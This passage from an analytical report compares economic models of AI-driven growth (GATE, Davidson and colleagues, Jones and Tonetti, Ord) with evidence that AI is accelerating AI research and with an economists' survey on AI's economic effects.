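| 2025 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 10% |
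| 2026 | 9.9 × 10^28 | 5.5 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^31 | 20% |
| 2027 | 6.8 × 10^29 | 4.0 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 33% |

In the first year, the training run becomes 100 times as large as the biggest one before it because the planner moves existing chips to training. No company could do that, since the chips belong to many owners who use them for other things. The early growth therefore depends heavily on one planner controlling all the world's computing power, and only slightly on better technology.

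### Fast growth with 30 percent of tasks automated

Epoch AI finds that growth may exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, which is surprising because the other 70 percent should act as a bottleneck. To see why this happens in the model, suppose digital labour is so cheap that automated tasks no longer limit output, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. With ordinary capital unchanged, the production equations then make output proportional to (1 − f)^(−1.65), where f is the share of tasks automated. Going from 10 to 30 percent automation therefore raises output by 51 percent.

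Growth is 23 percent a year if this takes two years and about 4 percent if it takes ten, so the result depends on rapid automation.

The 51 percent gain also depends on displaced workers finding other work immediately. If none of them do, the gain is 29 percent. With ρ at −5, the strongest bottleneck in GATE's recommended range, the gain is 22 percent even if all of them find work immediately. That is still 10 percent a year over two years, which fits Epoch AI's report that much tighter bottlenecks usually do not prevent a large acceleration. The gain also requires that AI can replace people without robots or other new equipment, and that firms use it as soon as it is worth the cost. These two conditions are the hardest to accept for growth in 2027.

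### Which inputs fix the date

In the GATE documentation, Epoch AI names the inputs that seem to matter most: the automation requirement, the shape of the curve relating compute to automated tasks, and the returns to research. The ceilings limit how far research can go, and the elasticity of substitution affects how much output is available to invest before full automation.

| Input | Default | Recommended range | Main basis for the default |
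|---|---|---|---|
| Automation requirement, M | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 | Ajeya Cotra's 2020 comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Gap between M₀ and M, as a share of the distance from the largest initial training run to M | 55% | 40% to 80% | Forecasts of what AI could automate within ten years |
| Ceiling on hardware efficiency | 100,000 times the 2025 level | 1,000 to 10 million times | Energy limits of current chip technology |
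| Ceiling on software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level | 50 to 100 million times | Rough arguments, including past progress |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Estimates for capital and labour in the US economy |

Some of the evidence behind *GATE* is weak, including the evidence for its ceiling on software efficiency. One estimate is that software could become 10 billion times as efficient, based on the smallest network that could recognise the images in a standard test. Another, based on a comparison with human learning, is a trillion times. The default is 10,000 times, which assumes that software can improve once more by as much as it has since 2014.

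Benzell and Fradkin changed two inputs in the public version. When they raised M to 10^41, the highest value allowed, AGI moved to the second half of the century, but the economy was still growing by about 10 percent a year in 2030. This happens because, with the default gap, M becomes about 30,000 times larger while M₀, where automation begins, becomes only about 100 times larger. AI still automates the easy tasks around the end of the 2020s. The last tasks require a training run of about 10^38.5 effective operations, and by the time runs approach that size, hardware and software are close to their ceilings and improve very slowly.

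In the other run, they cut the gap from 55 to 40 percent. Full automation came slightly later, and the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. This is because narrowing the gap leaves M unchanged but raises M₀ to about 10^32.2, so AI starts raising output later and there is less to invest. Fradkin found it suspicious that a parameter nobody can estimate shifts the results so much.

A lower requirement brings full automation much sooner. The update to Davidson's model described earlier used 10^32 operations, which is below the lowest value that Epoch AI recommends for GATE. With M at 10^32, the hand calculation above would reach full automation in 2027. Choosing investment inside the model therefore does little to reduce dependence on M. It may even increase that dependence, because a planner who can see that full automation is near will spend heavily to reach it.

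### What the add-ons change

The default planner knows exactly how much compute full automation requires and receives all the benefits of research. Two optional add-ons relax these assumptions, and a third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks.

The first add-on concerns research spillovers. Companies cannot charge for everything that others learn from their discoveries, so they do less research than would be best for society. The add-on makes research look less productive to the planner, by a default factor of 8. In *GATE*, the planner makes a plan based on this mistaken estimate and sticks to it, while the true productivity of research is unchanged. According to Epoch AI's documentation, however, the add-on also reduces the true returns, which would delay automation further.

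The second add-on makes the planner unsure how much work AI can ever do. For example, the planner may give even odds to full automation and to a permanent limit at 30 percent of tasks. The planner can't tell which is true until AI passes 30 percent, at which point it knows that full automation is possible and invests accordingly. In GATE, however, the most optimistic possibility the planner considers is always the true one. Doubt can delay full automation by discouraging investment, but to simulate a world without AGI, the user has to rule out full automation from the start.

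Epoch AI tested this even-odds case together with a spillover factor of 10. The spillover factor alone barely changed investment in 2025, but adding the uncertainty cut investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. When displaced workers also could not change tasks, growth was 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, about as fast as in the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century, and it still became explosive around full automation.

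The spillover factor has a small effect partly because it applies only to research, while much of the early jump in automation comes from buying chips and moving existing ones to training. The add-on also leaves out the fact that an AI company that builds a data centre captures only part of the value it creates for its customers.

### A planner in place of markets

GATE has no companies, prices, wages or interest rates. The paper acknowledges that this excludes competition between AI developers, market power and strategic decisions about when to release a system. The model is also harder to test, because it produces no interest rates to compare with those in financial markets.

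The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, calls the planner a reasonable starting point. Golub notes that with sufficiently complete markets, companies and households would make the same choices as the planner, apart from research spillovers. Golub mainly asks for the model to include taxes and subsidies on investment, which economists can easily add and which could greatly affect when automation happens. The spillover add-on partly meets this request. *GATE* also suggests simulating taxes on hardware or limits on large training runs, so a government could at least use the model to compare dates with and without such a policy.

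Benzell and Fradkin object more strongly. Benzell would replace the planner's objective with a saving rate that the user sets. Full automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. A single representative household cannot capture either effect. A user-set rate would also make the investment assumption easier to see and challenge. The date would still depend on the economy, because higher output would pay for more chips, but the share of output invested would no longer respond to how close full automation seemed.

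Competition might also waste computing power. Benzell points out that five leading laboratories may each train similar models, whereas the planner trains only one. He guesses that dividing training compute by five would cause a delay of only about a year. This is plausible, because if the default run reaches full automation between 2035 and 2040, C* has to grow roughly 3.5- to 7-fold a year, and at those rates a fivefold increase takes between 10 and 15 months.

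The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the paper for another outside review, thinks GATE is better than earlier takeoff models, including Davidson's, at representing how AI earns money through automation and how that money then pays for more chip factories. This is the main reason to use GATE for questions about investment, even if one doubts the amounts it predicts.

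### Tasks, robots and research

GATE uses a fixed list of tasks that differ only in how much compute AI needs to do them, and it treats physical work the same way as office work. The launch post says that AI would need robots or other equipment for many tasks, and that assuming otherwise makes some of the results unrealistic. Benzell argues that full automation would require replacing most of today's machinery, which could take a long time even with very capable software.

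New kinds of work could also keep people employed after AI has learned all the old ones. GATE leaves out new tasks, and Golub asks for a fuller discussion of how this affects the results. GATE's developers say that a model with new tasks is difficult to compute and that they hope to add some of this complexity later. If the list of tasks kept growing, f might stay below 1 indefinitely, so the omission affects whether AGI arrives in the model as well as when.

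Both reviewers question the use of a single elasticity. Benzell doubts that anyone could measure how easily hedge trimming substitutes for bus driving. He expects the bottlenecks to come from the minority of tasks that are close complements, so he recommends low values. Golub worries that the relationship between people and AI will change as AI improves, for instance if systems that once assisted experienced workers begin to supervise them. The paper acknowledges that real substitution patterns are more complex and change over time, but keeps ρ constant to make the model manageable. The choice of ρ affects growth considerably, with the output gain calculated above ranging from 22 to 51 percent.

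Golub's only real disagreement with GATE's developers is over their description of AI as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate. He argues that companies switch digital workers on and off as needed, so the economy accumulates algorithms and specialised capital instead. The developers defend the description as a simplification and a way to emphasise that AI may eventually replace every kind of human labour. The dispute does not affect the model's date for AGI, because the equations already track chips and software separately.

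Some omissions make GATE's dates too late. General productivity, the term A in the production equation, never rises, so AI invents no better medicines, materials or production methods. According to the paper, letting AI raise A would, for many settings, make growth accelerate without limit, which the planner's optimisation cannot handle. AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms only by increasing the output that funds it. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI can transform research while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Epoch AI says that GATE could produce such a leap in software only if the whole economy were growing at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent a year.

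Other omissions make the dates too early. The planner never runs out of training data. GATE also assumes that it doesn't matter how a given amount of effective compute is reached, although moving data between chips takes time that adding chips cannot reduce. The paper cites an estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that such delays could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Even with software at its ceiling, the default requirement of 10^34 effective operations would mean at least 10^30 actual operations, so the final training run could well run into this limit.

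### Whether the dates are forecasts

Epoch AI does not offer GATE's dates as its own forecasts. In the Epoch AI article that presents GATE's result of 23 percent growth in 2027, two of the model's developers, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, call such growth extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the probability of growth above 20 percent that year at about one in a thousand. However, the technical paper says that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets turn out to be competitive, though it also warns of a substantial upward bias from research spillovers.

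Epoch AI warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions close to and after full automation, the point that matters most here. Training is valuable in the model mainly because it automates more tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do everything that people can. In reality, companies would probably go on to train systems for work that no human can do.

Benzell and Fradkin also complain that GATE scarcely allows for a future without a takeoff. Even their most pessimistic settings for M gave very fast growth within a few years. The complaint is partly met by an option described in Epoch AI's documentation, which lets a user cap the share of tasks that can be automated at, say, 80 percent, so that AGI never arrives. But Epoch AI reports that if the cap is high enough, the economy behaves much as it would without one until it reaches the cap. The option is therefore of little use to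 someone who doubts that growth will surge in the next few years.

Potlogea and Ho reply to critics that GATE attracts objections from both sides. Economists say it leaves out slow adoption, robotics and market power, while some AI researchers think it treats research far too cautiously. The two developers conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will or won't happen. That advice is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model's dates are roughly right, because nobody has measured the opposing errors and they may not cancel out.

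The program can also settle on a path that is not the planner's best, especially with extreme settings. Epoch AI advises users who get an odd result to change an input slightly and see whether the outcome jumps. Anyone comparing two policies in GATE should do the same, since a one-year difference between their dates could come from the program's search rather than from the policies.

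## Growth models that date an explosion rather than AGI

GATE calculates when AI will be able to do every task. Two papers from 2026 instead calculate when economic growth would become explosive, which can happen while people still do most jobs. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek find that growth becomes explosive within six years of AI taking over software research. In the main scenario of Jones and Tonetti, growth is only 2.5 percent a year in 2075. Both papers build on semi-endogenous growth theory, and in both, better technology leads to more research. Their dates differ mostly because they start from different assumptions.

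### How research can feed on itself

Davidson and colleagues take the share of research that AI does as given and ask whether growth then keeps accelerating. With only one kind of technology, the condition takes a few lines to derive. Let S be the efficiency of AI software. Research improves it according to the semi-endogenous equation:

growth rate of S = θ · (research effort)^λ ÷ S^φ

With a constant number of human researchers, growth slows as S rises. Now suppose AI does all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step that changes the result: the amount of AI labour is computing power C multiplied by software efficiency S, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing research effort with C · S gives

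growth rate of S = θ · C^λ · S^(λ − φ)

With computing power constant, growth accelerates if λ is greater than φ and slows if λ is less than φ. For example, with λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23 percent. If φ is 1 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13 percent, so growth slows even though AI does all the work.

Partial automation makes the condition harder to meet. If AI supplies a share a of research effort and a fixed amount of human labour, L, supplies the rest, total effort is (C · S)^a · L^(1−a). Growth then accelerates only if a · λ is greater than φ. With λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, AI has to supply more than 62.5 percent of research effort.

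Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to a network of sectors in which progress in one helps research in others, which they call the technological feedback loop. Software and chips are an example, because better chips also run more AI researchers per dollar. The ratio r = λ/φ is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. If r is 0.6 for software, 10 percent more AI researchers make software 6 percent better. The better software supports 6 percent more researchers, the next round adds 3.6 percent, and the process dies out. If r is also 0.6 for chips, the first 10 percent improves both by 6 percent and so supports about 12 percent more researchers, and the process grows. When both fields are fully automated, the condition for growth is that their values of r add up to more than 1.

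The economic feedback loop works through money. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. A 10 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by more than 10 percent, because a richer economy also builds more equipment. If capital earns a share s of income, the rise is roughly 10 percent divided by (1 − s), or 15 percent when s is one third. Suppose one technology both raises output and makes AI researchers more efficient, and a fixed share of output buys computers for research. Growth is then explosive if

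r · [1 + 1/(1 − s)] > 1

The 1 in the bracket is the technological loop, and 1/(1 − s) is the economic loop. If research inputs must grow three times as fast as productivity, as they did over the past century, r is one third. If s is also one third, the left side is 0.83 and growth does not explode, but raising s to 0.6 brings the left side to 1.17, which makes growth explosive. Automation outside research matters because it raises s. In the full model, too, growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

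### Six years from when

Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity, the date at which a quantity in its equations becomes infinite, six years after AI begins doing all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress, but it does not calculate when AI will reach those levels of automation.

If AI replaces human researchers at a leading company in 2027, as the AI Futures Project considers probable, the singularity could come before about 2034, provided that the 5 percent elsewhere is also in place by then. If software research is fully automated in 2045 instead, the same simulation gives a date before 2051. The model therefore still requires an assumed date, but for a narrower event than AGI. That event is easier to observe, though its date is no easier to derive.

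The simple version also leaves out bottlenecks between tasks. Davidson and colleagues report that the result still holds with bottlenecks included if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Whether it holds therefore depends on the pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti try to derive from history.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call a task a weak link when nothing can fully make up for a shortage of it. They use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, lower than in Korinek and Suh's simulations or in GATE.

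Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, and machines become infinitely good at some of them while the amount of work on the others stays the same. If there are 17 such tasks, output rises to only 2.3 times its old level. If there are 19, it rises to 3.6 times.

The same reasoning applies to sectors of the actual economy. If tasks that account for a share c of total costs became unlimited, output would be multiplied by

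(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 1 percent with σ = 0.3 and by 2 percent with σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited output of cognitive work that costs a third of GDP, about half of what workers earn. GDP would rise by a little under 20 percent.

These figures leave out what displaced workers do next. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour there, the gain would be about 48 percent instead of 19. The software example needs no such correction, because software already does those tasks. But the example covers software only as a product. The explosion that Davidson and colleagues model comes from software that does research, so the figure of 1 or 2 percent doesn't contradict it.

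### How the model decides what to automate

In Korinek and Suh's model, the automation index rises at a set rate, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's, firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker. If a machine rents for $30 an hour and completes two units of a task, while a worker earns $20 and completes one, the machine costs $15 per unit and the worker $20, so the firm uses the machine. It would have switched as soon as the machine could complete 1.5 units an hour.

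When a task switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so productivity does not change at that moment. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023 if it had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if the machines already in use had kept improving at their actual pace.

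New ideas drive the process. In the main scenario, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas makes machines 4.1 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent more productive. More tasks then become cheaper to automate, which raises output, and a fixed share of output pays for research. Research uses the same mixture of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it is automated at the same rate. The model therefore derives the date when machines take over each task, but it assumes the order and difficulty of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti set these with a curve that fits the history, then vary its far end.

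The weakest part of that history is the measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in past years, a method they call heroic. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the economists' lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The feedback that accelerates growth in the simulations would then be much weaker.

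### The main and fastest scenarios

Both scenarios start in 2020. The main one continues the pattern of US private business. In the fastest, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| Version of March 2026 | Main scenario | Fastest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
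| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only in the distant future | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

In a third version of the long run, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth then rises very slowly towards 19 percent a year in the main scenario and explodes in the fastest scenario.

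In the main scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. The three possible endings also look the same for about 75 years. If this scenario is right, nobody could tell from growth statistics published this century whether the economy is heading for an explosion or stagnation.

The dates in the fastest scenario need adjusting because its economy is already growing at 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the rate in the main scenario, which Jones and Tonetti fitted to the actual economy. If machines began to improve at the pace assumed in the fastest scenario only in 2026, the singularity would come roughly six years later, in the first half of the 2060s.

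The results have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026) summarises a February talk in which the economists described explosive growth after a 75-year delay and infinite income in about two centuries. By March the paper included a path to infinite income before 2060. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, shows growth reaching 13 percent in the fastest scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", compared with nearly 10 percent in its March counterpart.

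### Is the assumed pace too slow?

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, accepts much of the model but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The blogger expects robots that match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, while the slower scenario implies they will arrive in the 2040s or later. The blogger argues that machine learning became general-purpose about a decade ago, when skills learned on one task began to carry over to others. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

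The elasticity would still matter once people are no longer the weak links, although the blogger argues otherwise. The same post expects energy and other physical limits to hold back growth after 2030, and the elasticity determines how much they would. The forecast about robots is the stronger objection, because if it is right, the historical rate of automation is the wrong number to use.

Coey also points out that in the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in fixed proportions, though companies have good reason to direct research at whatever is holding them back. AI may also change the research equation by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Parameters estimated from human research would then give dates that are too late.

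Jones argued in May, two months before the blog post, that change would be slower. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA race that showed they could work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

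These examples show that a single impressive ability doesn't automate a job, let alone an economy. But they all involve machines that could do only one kind of thing, so we can't infer from them what will happen with AI that learns new tasks as readily as people do. The disagreement is about how soon such AI will do physical work, and the rate of robot deployment over the next few years will be better evidence on that than another 70 years of historical data. Jones doesn't expect safety problems to hold off until growth speeds up, because weak links delay the benefits of AI, while damage to even one link can do great harm immediately.

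### Why the two papers disagree

Davidson and colleagues start their model after AI has automated software research, which may be the hardest step. Jones and Tonetti start theirs earlier, with the US economy of 2020, and have it automate the remaining tasks one after another.

The models also differ in how they treat software. Davidson and colleagues model software research as a separate sector whose output immediately adds more researchers. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, which initially grows by about 1 percent a year, whereas software efficiency has been growing by 70 to 150 percent a year. In models of this type, the time to a singularity is inversely proportional to the initial growth rate, so this choice alone can shorten the predicted time from decades to years.

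Weak links account for the rest. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, here called F. Growth can explode if F is above 1. They estimate it roughly as

F ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 percent is the yearly improvement in people's productivity, and 3 percent is the initial growth of total output. A low elasticity σ reduces F, and fast automation raises it.

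The two results are compatible in principle. A software explosion could begin in the 2030s and reach the rest of the economy slowly because care work and construction remained weak links. Treating software as a separate sector is more useful for forecasting AI capabilities, since software research depends on a different mix of inputs from GDP. For forecasting GDP, the weak links should count for more than they do in the six-year simulation. Most other models in this literature fall between the two papers. The 2026 scenarios have only a small innovation channel, while in GATE growth surges early because of investment.

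### How much the date depends on small numbers

Jones and Tonetti give a simplified formula for the time until income becomes infinite:

years to singularity = 1 / [(F − 1) × initial growth rate]

The table applies it to the fastest scenario, with σ = 0.3 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, and changes only the rate of automation.

| Human tasks automated per year | F | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|
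| 4% | 2.07 | 22 |
| 3% | 1.60 | 40 |
| 2.5% | 1.36 | 67 |
| 2% | 1.12 | 200 |
| 1.7% | 0.98 | Never |

Halving the rate of automation delays the singularity by almost 180 years, whereas a tenfold error in the requirement moved AGI by less than two years in the toy model at the start. The toy model's date depends on a logarithm. The singularity's date depends on how far F exceeds 1, so a small error in F can move it a lot when F is close to 1.

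The main scenario's F of 0.95 is close to that boundary and gives eventual growth of 19 percent a year. At 0.90, eventual growth would be 9 percent, and at 1 it would have no upper limit. Nobody can measure past automation accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

Even with F fixed, the date depends on how detailed the model is. For the fastest scenario, the simplified formula gives a singularity in the early 2040s, but the full simulation doesn't reach one until nearly 2060, because capital and the last human tasks adjust slowly.

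Whether a model predicts a singularity also depends on the form of its equation. Ord points out that economists usually make growth depend on a power of the current level. With a power law, any growth that is faster than exponential leads to a singularity, but with some other equations growth can accelerate forever without one. The following illustration compares two equations that both start with 10 percent growth and reach 14 percent when the level has doubled. In one, the growth rate rises with the square root of the level, and in the other it rises with the logarithm.

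| Year | Level, square-root version | Level, logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 16 | 11 |
| 18 | 100 | 25 |
| 20 | Infinite | 47 |

After ten years, no realistic measurement could tell these paths apart. Ten years later, one has reached infinity and the other has grown 47-fold. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. Growth rates can also keep rising without producing a singularity, as they would if monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and continued in that pattern.

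Ord's other objection is that each round of improvement takes time, because someone has to train the new AI before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that a singularity requires it to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, so larger improvements per round cannot make up for a fixed delay.

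An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the effect. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed has doubled only five times by then, so computers are 32 times as fast. After that, they become 16 times faster every year.

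Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and better pretraining takes months. Changes to the software around a model can take seconds, but improving only that software would soon stop helping. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate for a time, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate and finally level off. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait for each new model would also set a minimum generation time for one of these loops.

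The date of a singularity is thus the least reliable number these models produce. The date when growth passes some ordinary threshold is more robust. In the simplified formula, the growth rate doubles halfway to the singularity and reaches ten times its initial value only after 90 percent of the time has passed. In both versions in the table above, the growth rate first doubles after around 11 years, though only one version ever becomes infinite.

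A singularity in software efficiency would not necessarily mean AGI, either. Ord notes that recent progress has relied heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited effective compute might not make AI better than people at work whose quality is hard to score.

### Does AI already speed up AI research?

Both papers assume that AI progress feeds back into research, and two leading developers give different evidence on whether this is happening. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November, estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR, which had access to internal data, thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that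 METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

This is still better evidence than the staff surveys available earlier. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of such a survey in a risk report and found that the survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. By November, METR's estimate suggested that such an acceleration had happened.

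Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend result to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

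The two companies' reports can both be right. If only 12 percent of research work needs no human, people can put about 14 percent more effort into each remaining task, and the change in the pace of progress would be hard to notice. If 50 percent needs no human, the effort per task doubles, so a company somewhat further along could see a clear acceleration while another saw none. But code changes are an imperfect stand-in for research tasks, and the companies measure progress in different ways.

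The evidence from Anthropic supports the view that a feedback loop exists, and it counts against a model in which AI cannot affect research until it can do everything. It does not show that the loop is strong enough for an explosion. Progress speeds up while AI is taking over research tasks, even if λ is smaller than φ. Suppose λ = 0.5 and φ = 1, so that growth cannot explode, and automation raises research effort tenfold. Software then improves about three times as fast at first, but with constant computing power, progress returns to its original pace by the time efficiency has risen tenfold. An observer would still see a dramatic acceleration during the first few months, even though no explosion would follow.

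To tell the two cases apart, METR or the companies would have to repeat the measurement once AI does most research tasks and separate the effect of better software from that of more chips. Ord also suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling, the loop could not produce a singularity, however large the gain from each new model.

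## Surveys and market data as sources of probabilities

Neither kind of model supplies its own probabilities, so a forecaster has to get them elsewhere. In surveys, people state their probabilities directly. Markets offer indirect evidence, because firms that expect AI to transform the economy should be building data centres now, and investors with the same expectation should require a different interest rate on a 30-year loan.

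### The economists' survey

The Forecasting Research Institute invited 4,866 experts to take part in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago led with Otto Kuusela of the institute. The final sample has 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, along with 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. About 2.5 percent of the invited experts ended up in the sample, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. The institute weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for this, but that does not remove the bias that would result if people who take AI seriously were more willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

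Respondents divided 100 percent among three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

| Scenario | Software work | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
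| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The 14 percent for rapid progress is not a probability of AGI by 2030, because AI in that scenario surpasses people at most tasks but not all. Respondents also chose the scenario that matched best overall, so a world that falls somewhat short of the rapid scenario still counts as rapid if it is closer to it than to the moderate one.

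Economists differ widely around this average. A quarter gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Superforecasters averaged 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. A separate expert panel that considered the same scenarios in February 2026 gave rapid progress higher probabilities. The main survey closed that month, well before METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, so the 14 percent is probably too low now.

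The groups agree more closely on growth, at least for 2030. The table gives median forecasts of yearly US growth, averaged over the five years before each date. The probabilities in its second column come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | 2030, all things considered | 2030, if rapid | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
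| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists forecast growth in 2030 of 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Their uncertainty within a scenario was larger than the differences between scenarios. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10 percent chance of growth below 1.2 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth above 5.5 percent. The institute suggests that the forecasts may be too close to past growth because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

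### How the institute divides up the uncertainty

Economists' growth forecasts could vary because the economists disagree about AI progress, disagree about its economic effects, or are each unsure. The institute separates these causes with a variance decomposition.

The institute fits a normal distribution to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, once for the rapid scenario and once for the all-things-considered forecast. Because the second distribution must be a weighted mixture of all the scenarios, the institute can calculate what the economist implicitly expects if progress is not rapid. It leaves out economists whose answers are inconsistent with such a mixture. It then pools the rest as if drawing a scenario, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's distribution.

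Let Y be growth, R the scenario (rapid or not) and I the economist. E stands for an average and Var for a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

For growth in 2030, the standard deviation of the pooled forecasts is 1.49 percentage points, which makes the total variance 2.23.

| Part | How to calculate it | Variance | Share |
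|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | Average the variances of the economists' own distributions | 1.76 | 79% |
| Disagreement given a scenario | Measure how far economists' mean forecasts for the same scenario lie from each other | 0.36 | 16% |
| Differences between scenarios | Compare the pooled mean for rapid progress with the pooled mean for the rest | 0.11 | 5% |

With only two cases, the last part of the variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of rapid progress and d is how much it raises expected growth. Here p is 0.14 and d is about 1 percentage point, which gives 0.12, or roughly 5 percent of the total.

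The institute divides this 5 percent again. Only 0.3 percent of the total variance comes from economists giving rapid progress different probabilities, while 16 percent comes from their different views of what a given level of progress would do. The institute concludes that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued that they disagree about AI itself. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounts for 40 percent of the variance.

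### Why timing can still matter

The 5 percent is small because economists expect rapid progress to add only about one point to growth. Suppose they expected it to add ten points, which would still leave growth below the rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. With the same probability of rapid progress, the last part would then be 0.14 × 0.86 × 10² = 12, or about 85 percent of the total. The 5 percent therefore reflects economists' doubts about AI's effects and cannot reassure someone who does not share them.

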